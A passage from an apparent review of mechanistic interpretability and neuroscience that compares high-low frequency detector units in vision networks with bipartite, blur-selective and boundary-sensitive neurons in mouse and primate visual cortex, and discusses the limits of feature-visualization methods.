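These tests are good evidence that a difference in frequency excites the units. The evidence is less complete than it is for curve detectors, for which the group also sorted hundreds of photographs by hand and rebuilt the detectors with hand-set weights. Without similar sorting, it is hard to know what causes the high-low frequency detectors' many weaker responses.

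### Two components on opposite sides

A network could give a high-low frequency detector its orientation in at least two ways. The previous layer might contain small units that respond to a change in fineness in a particular direction, and the detector could combine several of them along the border it detects. Alternatively, the previous layer might contain units for fine texture and units for coarse texture, neither of which has a direction. The detector's orientation would then come from where it responds to each kind.

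The weights support the second possibility. Most of the third-layer units with strong connections to mixed3a unit 110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. One group responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. The same two groups provide input to the other detectors, in different spatial arrangements.

To check that the two groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used a method called non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple components. In this case, the approximation is

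W(k, p, d) ≈ H(k) · S_H(p, d) + L(k) · S_L(p, d)

where *W* is the weight from third-layer unit *k* at position *p* to detector *d*. *H* and *L* measure how much each third-layer unit contributes to the two components, and cannot be negative. *S_H* and *S_L* give the effect of each component at each position, and can be positive (excitation) or negative (inhibition).

The images computed for the two components showed a generic fine pattern and a generic coarse one. The group then tested the components with single-frequency images at many rotations. Rotation had little effect on either component's response, but one responded to high frequencies and the other to low. Each component combines several units, and the five largest contributions to the high-frequency component are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55.

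In each detector, the high-frequency component excites where the low-frequency component inhibits, and the reverse. The two patterns are nearly mirror images in strength, so a simplified detector needs only one set of spatial weights:

r = max(0, Σ w(p) · [h(p) − l(p)])

Here *h(p)* and *l(p)* are the strengths of the high- and low-frequency components at position *p*. Suppose the detector has a three-by-three filter with the rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1). The numbers are illustrative, but Schubert and colleagues noticed a 1-2-1 pattern in the columns of the real weights. Let *h* = 1 and *l* = 0 for a fine pattern, *h* = 0 and *l* = 1 for a coarse pattern, and *h* = *l* = 0 for a blank area.

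| Image | Left side or upper left | Right side or lower right | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, coarse on the right | +4 | +4 | 8 |
| Coarse on the left, fine on the right | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Coarse everywhere | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Same border as in the first row, tilted by 45° | +3 | +3 | 6 |
| Fine on the left, blank on the right | +4 | 0 | 4 |

If the border is horizontal, with the fine pattern on top, the response is 0 because the weights in each row cancel. In this way, two components with no preferred direction can produce a unit that has one. The formula has the same structure as the one for a double-opponent cell, with the difference between fine and coarse replacing the difference between L and M cones.

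In the last row of the table, the simplified detector gives half its maximum response even though a blank area replaces the coarse pattern. The blank area has no coarse pattern to excite the unit, but it has no fine pattern to inhibit it either. A strong response to a textured object against a clear sky would therefore not prove that the unit needs a coarse pattern.

The real wiring is more complicated. Unit 181 in the third layer already detects a contrast between textures. If the detectors used the direction of that contrast, the weights from unit 181 to detector 70 should form a positive stripe along the border, but unit 181 mostly contributes as another detector of fine texture. The high-frequency component also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, which may explain why the fine side of the computed images appears only in those colors.

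InceptionV1's architecture may make the components look cleaner than they otherwise would. The network squeezes the third layer's output into a few channels before applying the three-by-three filter, a step similar to the factorization. However, the group found similar components in networks without this squeeze.

### How later units use them

The detectors mainly help the network find where objects end. Schubert and colleagues ranked the units in the next layer, mixed3b, by the overall strength of their connections to the detectors. Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries of some kind. Others respond to bumps, textures or shapes such as an hourglass.

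Unit 345 in mixed3b detects vertical object boundaries. High-low frequency detectors with a vertical border excite it strongly, whether they prefer the fine pattern on the left or on the right. In the simplified example, two opposite detectors respond with 8 and 0 to one image and with 0 and 8 to its mirror image, so their sum is 8 for both images. Some second-layer units combine opposite Gabor filters in the same way. Unit 345 also receives input from units for edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines, so a change in fineness is one of several signals it uses.

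Ignoring which side has finer detail is useful because an object can be more or less detailed than its background. Inhibition from the detectors is also useful. For example, unit 314, which detects double boundaries, receives negative weights from detectors that would signal a border where the object should continue.

Some boundary units seem sensitive to what is on each side of the boundary. Unit 376, one of Schubert and colleagues' four main examples, prefers fur on one side. When Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder to mixed3b, the unit appeared to split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Since unit 376 has similar weights from opposite high-low frequency detectors, its fur preference probably comes from its other inputs.

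This account of how the network uses the detectors is based on its weights. The weights show that the connections are strong, but not how much worse the network would be at finding boundaries or classifying photographs without the detectors.

### Recurrence in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. To compare networks of different depths, they divided each layer's number by the total number of layers in its network. The units occur at about 29 percent of the depth in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and 33 percent in InceptionV1 and InceptionV4.

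The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, at least for AlexNet, because that network has only eight layers and moving the detectors by one layer would change the figure by more than 12 percentage points. Still, the detectors form early in all four networks, after the first edge filters and well before units for whole objects.

The group also repeated the factorization in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and each time found one high-frequency and one low-frequency component, with opposite signs on the two sides. This is evidence that these networks build the detectors the same way, which is the strictest kind of match. Finding the two components is partly expected, because a unit that prefers fine texture on one side and coarse on the other needs information about both. But the networks could have used small oriented units instead, and apparently none of them did.

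All of these networks were trained on ImageNet. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, the group found "candidate" detectors in three orientations. They called these approximate, and three orientations are too few to show that the network has a complete family.

The researchers picked the examples by eye and did not report how many units in each network qualify, or any measure of how similar the units are. Later work has not clearly filled this gap. Gorton's autoencoders covered part of mixed3a, but the systematic tests were on curves in the next layer.

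The best place to look for high-low frequency detectors in transformers is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which labels features from every layer by hand. The paper cites Schubert and colleagues and reports low-frequency textures, but none of its eleven categories is for borders between fine and coarse patterns. The researchers could have filed such a feature under "texture" or "miscellaneous", and they ran dedicated tests only for curve and position detectors. Early features in these transformers also respond mostly to single patches, which may be too small to hold a fine pattern next to a coarse one. So it is unclear whether transformers have these detectors.

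### Blur-contrast boundary units in AlexNet

More than a year before Schubert and colleagues' article, the neuroscientists Entezari and Bair described similar-looking units in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (2019). They wanted to know what kinds of photographs might excite V4 neurons that respond best to slightly blurred shapes. They used AlexNet as a stand-in because researchers can test its units with millions of images. Schubert and colleagues do not cite this work, so the two descriptions appear to be independent.

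Entezari and Bair showed AlexNet the 362 silhouettes from the V4 experiments at seven levels of blur, from none to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 32 pixels. They classified a unit as potentially blur-selective if its strongest response occurred at an intermediate level of blur and its average response at that level exceeded its averages for the sharpest and the blurriest shapes. In the second layer, Conv2, 28 of 256 units met both conditions. Only seven passed a stricter test, which required the average at that intermediate level to exceed the unit's strongest response to any unblurred or maximally blurred shape.

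The researchers then searched about 36.5 million patches of photographs for the ones that most excited and most suppressed each unit. Five of the seven units responded most to regions that were blurry throughout, and one often responded most to gradual shading, such as light on a rounded surface. The last, Conv2-041, responded most to a blurry or blank area at the lower left with a fine texture at the upper right, and the opposite arrangement suppressed it most. Entezari and Bair called units of this type "blur-contrast boundary" units and predicted that the visual cortex contains similar cells, several years before Ding and colleagues described two-part cells in mice.

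The silhouette test is poorly suited to finding these units because it blurs the whole shape. If a unit prefers blur on one side and sharp detail on the other, blurring both sides also removes the detail it prefers. Conv2-115, for example, prefers sharp objects at the lower left against a blurred background, yet blurring the silhouettes generally suppressed its response.

Entezari and Bair looked at the preferred and suppressive patches of all 256 units in Conv2. They judged 36 of them (14 percent) to be mainly blur-contrast boundary units, and another 16 (6 percent) to have this as a secondary preference. This is the closest thing to a count of high-low frequency detectors in a whole layer, although it depends on judgment by eye.

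Similar units appear deeper in AlexNet. About 11 percent of the units in Conv3 passed the strict test, and many of them were blur-contrast boundary units. The unit Conv5-099 responds most strongly to a blurred area surrounded by sharp forms, and sharp objects surrounded by blur suppress it. Entezari and Bair think this unit may combine boundary units from earlier layers, much as mixed3b units in InceptionV1 combine high-low frequency detectors.

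### Are they the same feature?

Both groups found units in AlexNet's second layer that respond when there is fine detail on one side and none on the other. In both accounts, the reverse arrangement inhibits the units, and the texture's orientation matters little. Entezari and Bair also compared their units to double-opponent color cells. No one has checked whether the two groups picked the same units.

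Their definitions differ, however. Entezari and Bair included units that prefer fine texture next to a blank area, noting that early layers do not clearly separate blank areas from blurry ones. They also included Conv2-203, which prefers small red objects next to a plain whitish area, and suspected that brightness affects Conv2-041. Schubert and colleagues used a narrower definition: a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. This may partly explain why Entezari and Bair counted 36 of 256 units in one layer, while Schubert and colleagues counted 15 of 256 in a layer of another network. The networks themselves may also differ.

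A single experiment could resolve much of this. Entezari and Bair concluded that researchers need a set of stimuli with borders defined by blur, and the patterns that Schubert and colleagues drew for InceptionV1 come close. Showing these patterns to all 256 Conv2 units, along with versions in which the coarse side is blurred or blank, would give a count based on measurements and show which units need a coarse pattern and which need only the fine pattern to end.

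It is not clear why high-low frequency detectors form. Cameras blur whatever is out of focus, and photographers usually keep the subject sharp. Entezari and Bair point out that image collections for classification contain many birds and insects in focus against blurry backgrounds, so blur helps locate the object. Researchers have found these units only in networks trained on photographs, including the one trained on Places. The detectors could therefore reflect a general way of finding objects, or a habit of photographers that networks have learned to use.

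## Do animal brains have anything like high-low frequency detectors?

The closest candidates so far are cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. In one part of such a cell's receptive field, a certain texture excites the cell even when the texture is shifted. In the rest of the field, only one particular pattern excites it. The textured part usually prefers finer detail, so most of these cells have a fine side and a coarse side, as the network units do. Ding and colleagues described these cells in 2026 and call them "bipartite". The evidence in primates is less direct and concerns blur and the perception of figures.

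### Twenty images for one neuron

Awake mice stood on a treadmill with their heads fixed and looked at 5,100 grayscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second, while a two-photon microscope recorded thousands of neurons in the upper layers of V1. Overnight, the researchers used the recordings to train a digital twin, a model that predicts each neuron's response. The twin has three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a small set of weights for each neuron. Other parts of the model correct for eye movements, running and pupil size. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71.

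For each neuron, a program computed the most exciting input (MEI). It then made twenty noisy copies of the MEI and adjusted them to minimize

loss = mean[max(0.85 − rᵢ / r_MEI, 0)] − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

where *rᵢ* is the predicted response to image *Iᵢ*, *r_MEI* is the predicted response to the MEI, and *d* is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. The first term penalizes weak images. An image that evokes 80 percent of the MEI response adds to the loss, and one that evokes 90 percent adds nothing. The second term rewards the program for pushing apart whichever two images are most alike, which keeps the twenty from gathering in a few clusters. The constant λ sets the balance between the terms. The researchers chose the largest value that kept every image at 85 percent or more.

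Some neurons had sets of images that resembled those of simulated simple cells, and a few had sets that resembled those of simulated complex cells. Other sets looked like crops from different places in a single texture. For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same in all twenty versions while the other part looked like different crops of a texture.

To compare neurons, Ding and colleagues calculated a diversity index from *d*, the average distance between a neuron's images:

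D = (d − d_simple) / (d_complex − d_simple)

An ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The mouse neurons' scores filled the range in between without forming separate groups.

The next day, the researchers showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images evoked 75 percent of the response to the MEI, compared with the 85 percent the twin predicted. To check whether any image resembling the MEI would do as well, the researchers made two sets of control images that were closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images. Random alterations of the MEI evoked 55 percent of the response to the varied images, and patches of photographs evoked 63 percent. The neurons' tolerance therefore depends on the kind of change to the MEI, not only on its size.

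Mouse V1 responds differently to the images, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that mice see too poorly to tell them apart. A program used the activity of the V1 population to identify which of two varied images a mouse was seeing, with a median accuracy of 80 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

Few photographs excite these neurons as strongly as their MEIs do. In a search of 41 million ImageNet patches with the twin, about 0.006 percent reached 85 percent of the predicted MEI response. An experimenter using only photographs could easily have missed the two-part structure.

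### One part pattern, one part texture

The varied images suggested a formula for what a bipartite cell prefers:

image = m_V · T + m_F · MEI

Here *T* is a sheet of texture that a program computes for the neuron, and the masks *m_V* and *m_F* mark two non-overlapping regions of the receptive field. The image shows a random cut from the texture in the "variable" region *m_V* and always the same piece of the MEI in the "fixed" region *m_F*. The program found the variable region by looking for the pixels that differed most among the twenty images.

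Ding and colleagues showed mice images built from this formula, along with versions in which texture filled the whole receptive field. They also blanked out or replaced one region at a time.

| Image shown to the mouse | Response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern in one region, texture in the other | 86% | Varied images |
| Texture everywhere | 31% | Varied images |
| MEI with the fixed region blanked out | 74% | Complete MEI |
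| MEI with the variable region blanked out | 33% | Complete MEI |
| Fixed region refilled with random photograph patches | 55% | Two-part images |
| Texture swapped for another neuron's texture | 74% | Two-part images |

The two-part images drove the neurons nearly as well as the unconstrained varied images. Images filled with texture worked much worse, so most of these neurons tolerate shifts in only part of the field. Both regions contribute to the response, but the variable region contributes more. Blanking a region left some of it visible, so removing it completely would probably reduce the response further.

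*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the 2025 preprint of the same study by Ding, Tran and colleagues, reports figures for two alternatives to the two-part description. In the first, each region contains its own texture. This gives the program more freedom, yet according to the twin the resulting images evoked only 69 percent of the response to the two-part images. In the second, fixed pattern and texture overlap across the whole field, as if the cell were a blend of a simple and a complex cell. These images reached 88 percent of the response and 75 percent of the diversity. Because this gap in response is smaller, the evidence for two separate regions is weaker than the evidence against two textures.

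It is harder to say how common these cells are. The method divides every neuron's field into two regions, even a simulated simple cell's. The researchers also calculated an index of how well the response holds up as the variable region grows, with medians of 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. They set no value of the index above which a cell counts as bipartite, so there is no count to compare with the 15 of 256 units in InceptionV1's fourth layer. In nine of the 14 mice, they chose neurons with above-average invariance for the playback experiments, though they confirmed the findings with randomly chosen neurons in the other five.

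### Which side prefers finer detail?

The formula does not require the two regions to differ in spatial frequency. Ding and colleagues looked for a difference in 1,200 randomly selected neurons from six mice. The frequency content of a small, irregular region is hard to measure, so they compared each neuron's whole two-part image with the same image after refilling the fixed region from the neuron's own texture. If the refilled image has finer detail overall, the texture must be finer than the pattern it replaced. The texture was finer for about 77 percent of neurons and coarser for about 5 percent. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences.

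The researchers then filled the fixed region with 10,000 patches from photographs of birds, leaving the variable region as it was in the MEI, and had the twin predict the responses. They also did the reverse. Finer detail in the fixed region was correlated with a weaker response in 79 percent of neurons, and finer detail in the variable region with a stronger response in 65 percent. These are the directions expected for a high-low frequency detector, but the median correlations were only −0.14 and 0.09. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in response, so the fineness of the detail matters much less than what the patch shows.

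The bird pictures came from a collection of 11,788 photographs in which people had outlined every bird, so the researchers could test whether the division inside a receptive field lines up with the edge of an object. For each neuron, they compared the 100 patches that the twin predicted would excite it most with 100 random ones. The variable region lined up with the bird, and the fixed region with the background, better in the most exciting patches for 51 percent of neurons and worse for 5 percent.

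Photographers tend to keep a bird sharp and its surroundings blurred, so a cell that merely prefers fine detail on one side would pass this test. To separate the cues, the researchers kept the birds' outlines and replaced everything else with stripes. A quarter of the new images had a single set of stripes throughout. In the others, the stripes inside and outside the bird differed in orientation, spatial frequency, or both. The researchers then used the twin to find each neuron's preferred patch among millions.

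Nearly all the mouse neurons (99.1 percent) preferred an image with a boundary, whereas most simulated simple cells (83 percent) and complex cells (75 percent) preferred uniform stripes.

The figure of 99.1 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because three-quarters of the images already had a boundary. The simulated cells were also built so that uniform stripes are close to their ideal stimulus, while a neuron with any irregularity in its receptive field would probably respond more strongly to some two-part image. The result shows that these neurons are not plain stripe detectors, but it does not show that they detect the edges of objects.

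Among the three boundary types, 39.2 percent of neurons preferred a difference in frequency alone, 21.6 percent a difference in orientation alone, and 38.3 percent a difference in both. If neurons had no preference among the types, about a third would have favored each. Frequency therefore matters more than orientation, but orientation matters too, and the network detectors are not known to use it in this way.

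The variable region tended to line up with the bird when the stripes inside the bird were fine and those outside were coarse. When the arrangement was reversed, the alignment was worse for 66 percent of neurons and better for 23 percent. The division follows the fine and coarse areas rather than objects as such.

"Fine" is relative here, because the researchers based the range of spacings on the stripes that mouse neurons respond to most strongly. The fine stripes repeated every 6 to 16 degrees, or three to eight thumb-widths at arm's length, and the coarse ones every 16 to 58 degrees. At the widest spacings, a small region of the receptive field could hold only a light or a dark part of one stripe. Some of the frequency boundaries may therefore also have been brightness boundaries, even though the researchers gave the two sets of stripes the same average brightness and contrast.

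### Is the preference in the cells or in the twin?

The mice saw the varied images, the two-part images and the blanked and refilled versions, but not the striped birds. In a University of Göttingen press release, senior author Andreas Tolias said that the cells respond to "differences in texture or spatial frequency", but for frequency boundaries his statement describes the twin rather than the mice.

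The twin is itself a convolutional network, trained on neurons' responses to ImageNet photographs. High-low frequency detectors form in convolutional networks that learn from ImageNet, so the twin could have a tendency toward them that the neurons it models lack.

The simulated cells are the best evidence against this worry. Ding and colleagues calculated how 60 ideal simple cells and 60 ideal complex cells would respond to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, added noise, and trained twins of the same design on those responses. If the design or the photographs produced the two-part structure, the simulated cells should have shown it too, but they had neither a clear frequency bias nor a preference for boundaries. This test is limited to cells that are easy to model, so it doesn't show how the twin behaves when it has to approximate a neuron with complicated preferences.

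As further controls, the researchers started the optimization from different images, retrained the twin from scratch, measured differences between images by predicted V1 activity instead of by pixels, and used a second network design and a different procedure for generating images. Each time, the new images for a neuron closely resembled its original ones. In three further mice, they first trained a twin on responses to movies and then derived a second twin from its predictions for photographs. The varied images from the second twin evoked 80 percent of the MEI response, again close to the 85 percent target.

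A recording error could also make a cell look bipartite. If light from two neighboring neurons mixes under the microscope, a simple cell and a texture cell can look like one cell with two halves. Electrodes do not have this problem, though they can pick up several neurons at once. In recordings from six mice with fine electrode probes, cells in the same layers had similar index values. According to the preprint, signals that the software could not assign to a single neuron scored higher, as would be expected from mixing. Among well-separated neurons, though, the scores were unrelated to how contaminated the signal was. Training on trials with small or large eye movements also made no difference. The two regions did not correspond to the center and surround of an ordinary receptive field.

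These checks make it likely that the neurons themselves have the two-part structure. The evidence for the frequency boundaries is weaker. The twin predicted responses to images made from its own optimization well, with a median correlation of about 0.75, but stripes inside the outline of a bird are very different from both those images and the photographs it learned from. The researchers could easily test the frequency boundaries directly by showing the striped images to the same neurons, because they already have the images and the means to do so.

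### How close is the parallel with the network units?

Ding and colleagues write that the mouse neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. The parallel holds fairly well if a match only requires the same preferred stimulus. Most of the mouse neurons and all of the network units prefer finer detail on one side than on the other, and in both systems the boundary between the sides often falls on the edge of an object.

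A high-low frequency detector in a network responds to texture on both sides, whereas a bipartite cell in the mouse responds to texture only on its fine side. Its coarse side needs one particular pattern, and images with two textures excited these cells less. A bipartite cell resembles a texture detector joined to a simple cell, while a network detector resembles two texture detectors with opposite signs.

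The two sides also contribute less equally in the mouse neurons. In the simplified version of the network detector, blanking out either side halves the response. The mouse neurons lost about a quarter of their response without the fixed region and two-thirds without the variable one.

In the network, fine texture on the coarse side inhibits the unit. Mouse neurons may behave similarly. They responded less when the fixed region held random photograph patches than when it was blank, which suggests that the wrong pattern inhibits them. The two figures have different baselines, however, so the comparison is rough.

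Part of the difference in tolerance may come from the methods. If a coarse pattern repeats over a distance wider than the region it occupies, moving it can turn a light region dark, and a neuron that is sensitive to brightness will then seem to need a fixed pattern. Nobody seems to have made twenty varied images for InceptionV1's detectors. The varied batch that Schubert and colleagues computed for one unit did not settle whether the coarse side can shift freely. The procedure that Ding and colleagues used grew out of earlier work on artificial networks, and applying it to the fifteen units would require no animals. If the coarse sides of some units also turned out to be fixed, the match would be much closer.

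The wiring of bipartite cells is still almost unknown. In MICrONS, a dataset that links neurons' responses to their wiring, Ding and colleagues analyzed 19 neurons with 706 connections to 570 partners in the upper layers of V1. They compared these with 18,162 pairs whose branches passed within five micrometers of each other without connecting.

Connected neurons preferred more similar images than unconnected ones did. In connected pairs, the receiving neuron's diversity index was on average 0.16 higher than the sending neuron's, compared with 0.14 in unconnected pairs. The 0.02 difference is small (P = 0.04), though neurons with a low index also formed more synapses for each millimeter that their branches ran alongside another cell's.

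We know how the network detectors are built, but we can't tell from these data how a bipartite mouse cell is built, because 706 connections to 570 neurons is little more than one known input per neuron. Showing that a bipartite cell combines a fine-texture input on one side with a coarse input on the other would take many inputs to the same cell. Ding and colleagues expect this to become possible as more of the dataset is traced by hand and by software.

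### From preprint to publication

The 2025 preprint made a bolder claim about networks than the published paper. Its abstract ended by suggesting that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract does not mention artificial networks' units. The preprint's discussion described a "striking resemblance", which the published version changed to a close parallel. Both versions suggest that two-part cells with a frequency bias "may be a common feature" of biological and artificial vision.

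The published version's wording fits the evidence better. Neither version includes an experiment on a network unit, so the comparison is between the study's own data and Schubert and colleagues' description. One species and four or five networks would also be a small basis for a claim about universal representations.

The order of discovery, which Olah and colleagues thought very important, counts in the finding's favor. Schubert and colleagues described the detectors in 2021, and the mouse study first appeared as a preprint in 2023. The researchers searched for varied images without assuming any feature in advance, and they formed the frequency hypothesis only after they had seen the two-part structure. However, they knew the network literature, and they later tested specifically for frequency.

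### Blur and boundaries in primates

Macaques have neurons in V4 that respond to blur, and these neurons led Entezari and Bair to their AlexNet experiments. Blurring an edge removes its fine detail, so a neuron sensitive to blur is also, in a sense, sensitive to spatial frequency. Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy tested 65 neurons in *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* (2018), using silhouettes from the set that physiologists use to study curvature, at up to nine levels of blur.

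The responses of 42 neurons fell as the blur increased. Eleven neurons responded best to an intermediate amount of blur, which strengthened their responses to preferred shapes more than to others. Seven responded least at intermediate levels. The remaining five had a weak preference for some blur. The researchers could describe the results with a model in which a separate blur signal multiplies the neuron's response to shape.

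Blurring a silhouette also spreads it outward, lowers its average contrast and rounds off its corners, so Oleskiw and colleagues tested whether these changes could explain the neurons' responses. Making the shapes 10 percent larger or smaller did not alter the preference for blur in any of 26 neurons. Sharp shapes with the same average contrast as the blurred ones produced a different pattern of responses in 31 of 34 neurons. A model of each neuron's curvature preference could not account for the responses to blurred shapes.

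The experiment shows that V4 neurons carry information about blur. It doesn't show that any of them compare a fine side with a coarse one, because the whole outline was blurred and neither side had any texture. The eleven V4 neurons that prefer some blur could be a mixture, like the AlexNet units that passed Entezari and Bair's blur test, most of which preferred blur throughout. Showing the neurons a textured area next to a blurred one would reveal which of them respond to the border.

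Ding and colleagues cite 1986 experiments in which Klymenko and Weisstein found that a difference in spatial frequency can determine which part of a picture people see as the figure and which as the background. People often see the finer region as the figure. The variable, finer region of the mouse cells tends to line up with birds in photographs, and Ding and colleagues suggest that mice and primates may separate objects from backgrounds in a similar way.

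Mice and primates may differ overall in how they separate objects from backgrounds. In *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained mice to touch the side of a screen that contained a square. In one version, the square's stripes ran at right angles to the background's. In another, the square and background had the same kind of random, natural-looking texture, and only their opposite motion revealed the square. The mice reached 88 percent correct on the striped version after seven days, but only about 71 percent on the textured version after 13 days. Two macaques scored above 90 percent on every version in their first session.

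More gradual training brought three of four mice to good scores on the random textures. They did just as well when nothing moved but fell to about 60 percent, near chance, on new textures, because they had memorized which texture went with which side. Treeshrews also failed to transfer the skill to new textures, while macaques and mouse lemurs, which are primates, succeeded. In mouse visual cortex, Luongo and colleagues found no neurons that signaled the figure regardless of its texture. Macaques have neurons in V2 and V4 that signal which side of an edge belongs to the object, even when motion alone defines the edge.

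These results do not conflict with the existence of bipartite cells. The random textures inside and outside the square had the same mix of frequencies, so a cell that responds to a change from fine to coarse would have had nothing to detect. If anything, the results suggest a use for such cells in an animal that relies on texture differences to find objects. A simple feedforward network also reproduced the way the mice's performance depended on texture. In this respect, mice seem closer than macaques to the networks in which researchers found high-low frequency detectors.

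A cell type that is useful to a mouse may therefore be rarer, or have a different role, in a primate. Ding and colleagues name nonhuman primates as an important next comparison because primate V1 is organized like mouse V1 in some ways but not others. The striped birds would be suitable stimuli for that comparison if shown at a much finer scale, with recordings from V1, V2 and V4.

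## Which differences of method limit the comparison?

A comparison between a network unit and a neuron usually combines two experiments by different groups. The groups chose their units and neurons differently, showed them different images and measured different things. Some of these differences make a match look closer than it is, and others can hide a real match.

### Choosing units and neurons

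Anyone with a copy of a network can test every unit in it, as Pospisil and colleagues did with AlexNet. But the best-known network features come from a few families in InceptionV1 that the OpenAI group studied at length. Physiologists cannot sample neurons as freely, and they often keep only those that suit their stimuli, as Pasupathy and Connor did in V4.

Studies that use digital twins filter the neurons further, usually keeping only those that the twin predicts well. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* required a correlation above 0.4 between predicted and recorded responses, which kept 98 percent of the neurons from macaque V1 but only 52 percent of those from V4. The V4 twins used features from a network trained to classify photographs, so the rule tends to drop the V4 neurons that such features describe poorly, which are the ones least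 likely to resemble a network unit.

Comparing the clearest curve detectors with the clearest curvature-tuned neurons favors a match, and choosing both at random would avoid this bias. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people understand units in InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied images that strongly excite a unit, then picked which of two new photographs would excite it more. They did slightly better with units that experts had hand-picked than with random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about published examples, although an experiment with ten participants could have missed a modest difference.

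### Bars, shapes and photographs

An animal can view only a limited number of images in a recording session, so physiologists have relied on small sets of bars, stripes or silhouettes. Network researchers can search millions of photographs. Pospisil and colleagues showed that small sets can mislead when AlexNet's unit for the category "red wolf" passed the silhouette test for curvature detectors.

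Simple stimuli can cause trouble even earlier, when the physiologist uses them to find a neuron's receptive field. Fu (2023) automated this step for three networks in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Fu showed each unit 33,984 black or white bars varying in length, width, orientation and position, then took the bars that evoked at least half of the unit's strongest bar response and summed them, weighted by response, to map its receptive field.

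In a network, researchers can check a map of the pixels that excite a unit by using a second method. Fu took the 100 photograph patches that excited a unit most and traced which pixels had raised its response. Covering parts of the photographs with noise and measuring the change in the unit's response gave almost identical maps.

In AlexNet's second layer, the bar maps were usually centered in the right place, with a correlation of 0.81 between the horizontal centers of the two kinds of map. In deeper layers the agreement soon broke down, and the bar maps were often too small, irregular or off center. Unit Conv3-50, for example, prefers a magenta spot near the middle of its field, but mapping with black and white bars placed the field to one side. Colored bars corrected this error but did not change the overall decline. VGG-16 showed a similar decline, while in ResNet-18 the agreement rose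 and fell from layer to layer for unclear reasons.

The most likely reason for the decline is that bars excite deeper units only weakly. In AlexNet, a unit's response to its best bar was usually less than half its average response to its ten best photographs, and some units did not respond positively to any bar. Fu also tried to map the fields with Pasupathy and Connor's silhouettes, but adding up whole shapes filled the maps with traces of the shapes themselves.

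V4 neurons also tend to respond more to photographs than to simple shapes, so mapping their receptive fields with bars could produce similar errors. A physiologist would then center the test shapes on the wrong spot, which could distort the neuron's apparent orientation tuning and its tolerance to changes in position. Such errors affect only the biological side of a comparison, so they are more likely to hide a match than to create one. However, V4 neurons may respond to bars better than AlexNet's units do, and nobody has a reference map of a real neuron to check against.

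Photographs, by contrast, excite units strongly but do not show which part of the picture was responsible. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, whole photographs were often useless for interpreting early features, because such a feature may respond to a single small patch, so the researchers displayed the patches instead. Researchers have tested the best-supported features, such as InceptionV1's curve detectors, with both photographs and controlled drawings.

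### How reliable are computed images?

Much of the evidence for network features comes from feature visualization. In a study by Borowski and colleagues, participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time after studying its computed images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After studying photographs that strongly excited the unit, they chose correctly 92 percent of the time and answered faster.

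Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to nine networks and 767 units. They drew a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that later layers, which have more units, would not dominate. Photographs helped participants more than computed images did in every network where the researchers compared the two. Participants first judged the photographs that excite a unit most and least. For two networks, the researchers then made the task harder by having participants judge slightly less extreme photographs. Performance fell close to chance when computed images were the guide, and also dropped sharply when photographs were. People who have seen the images that excite a unit most may therefore know little about its ordinary responses.

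Even these scores are probably too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with reference images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which give almost no information about what excites it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for one network and 53.6 percent for another. They also saw images that excite the unit least, so they could work out the answer by elimination.

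*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether computed images help people identify what causes a unit to respond. Participants scored 67 percent with these images, only slightly better than with no reference images and no better than with photographs or blurred images.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested more fundamentally whether computed images reflect how a network recognizes photographs. It used units in InceptionV1's last layer, whose function is known because each stands for one category. If a computed image for "cat" reflects how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the layers, computed images produced activations no more similar to those for photographs of the same category than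 photographs of unrelated categories did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses cannot guarantee good predictions of its responses to other images. If the responses always lie between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5, and no way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. Two units can share their best and worst images and differ on everything in between, much as a simple cell and a complex cell can share a preferred patch of stripes. Guaranteeing a smaller error requires much stronger knowledge, for example that the response is a straight-line function of a single number.

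The proof rules out guarantees, but computed images may still be useful in practice. The experiment concerned images computed for the last layer, so it does not show that those for curve detectors are misleading. Other tests also strongly support curve detectors, while the case for high-low frequency detectors depends more on computed images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to explore what a unit does, not to confirm it, and combining them with other methods.

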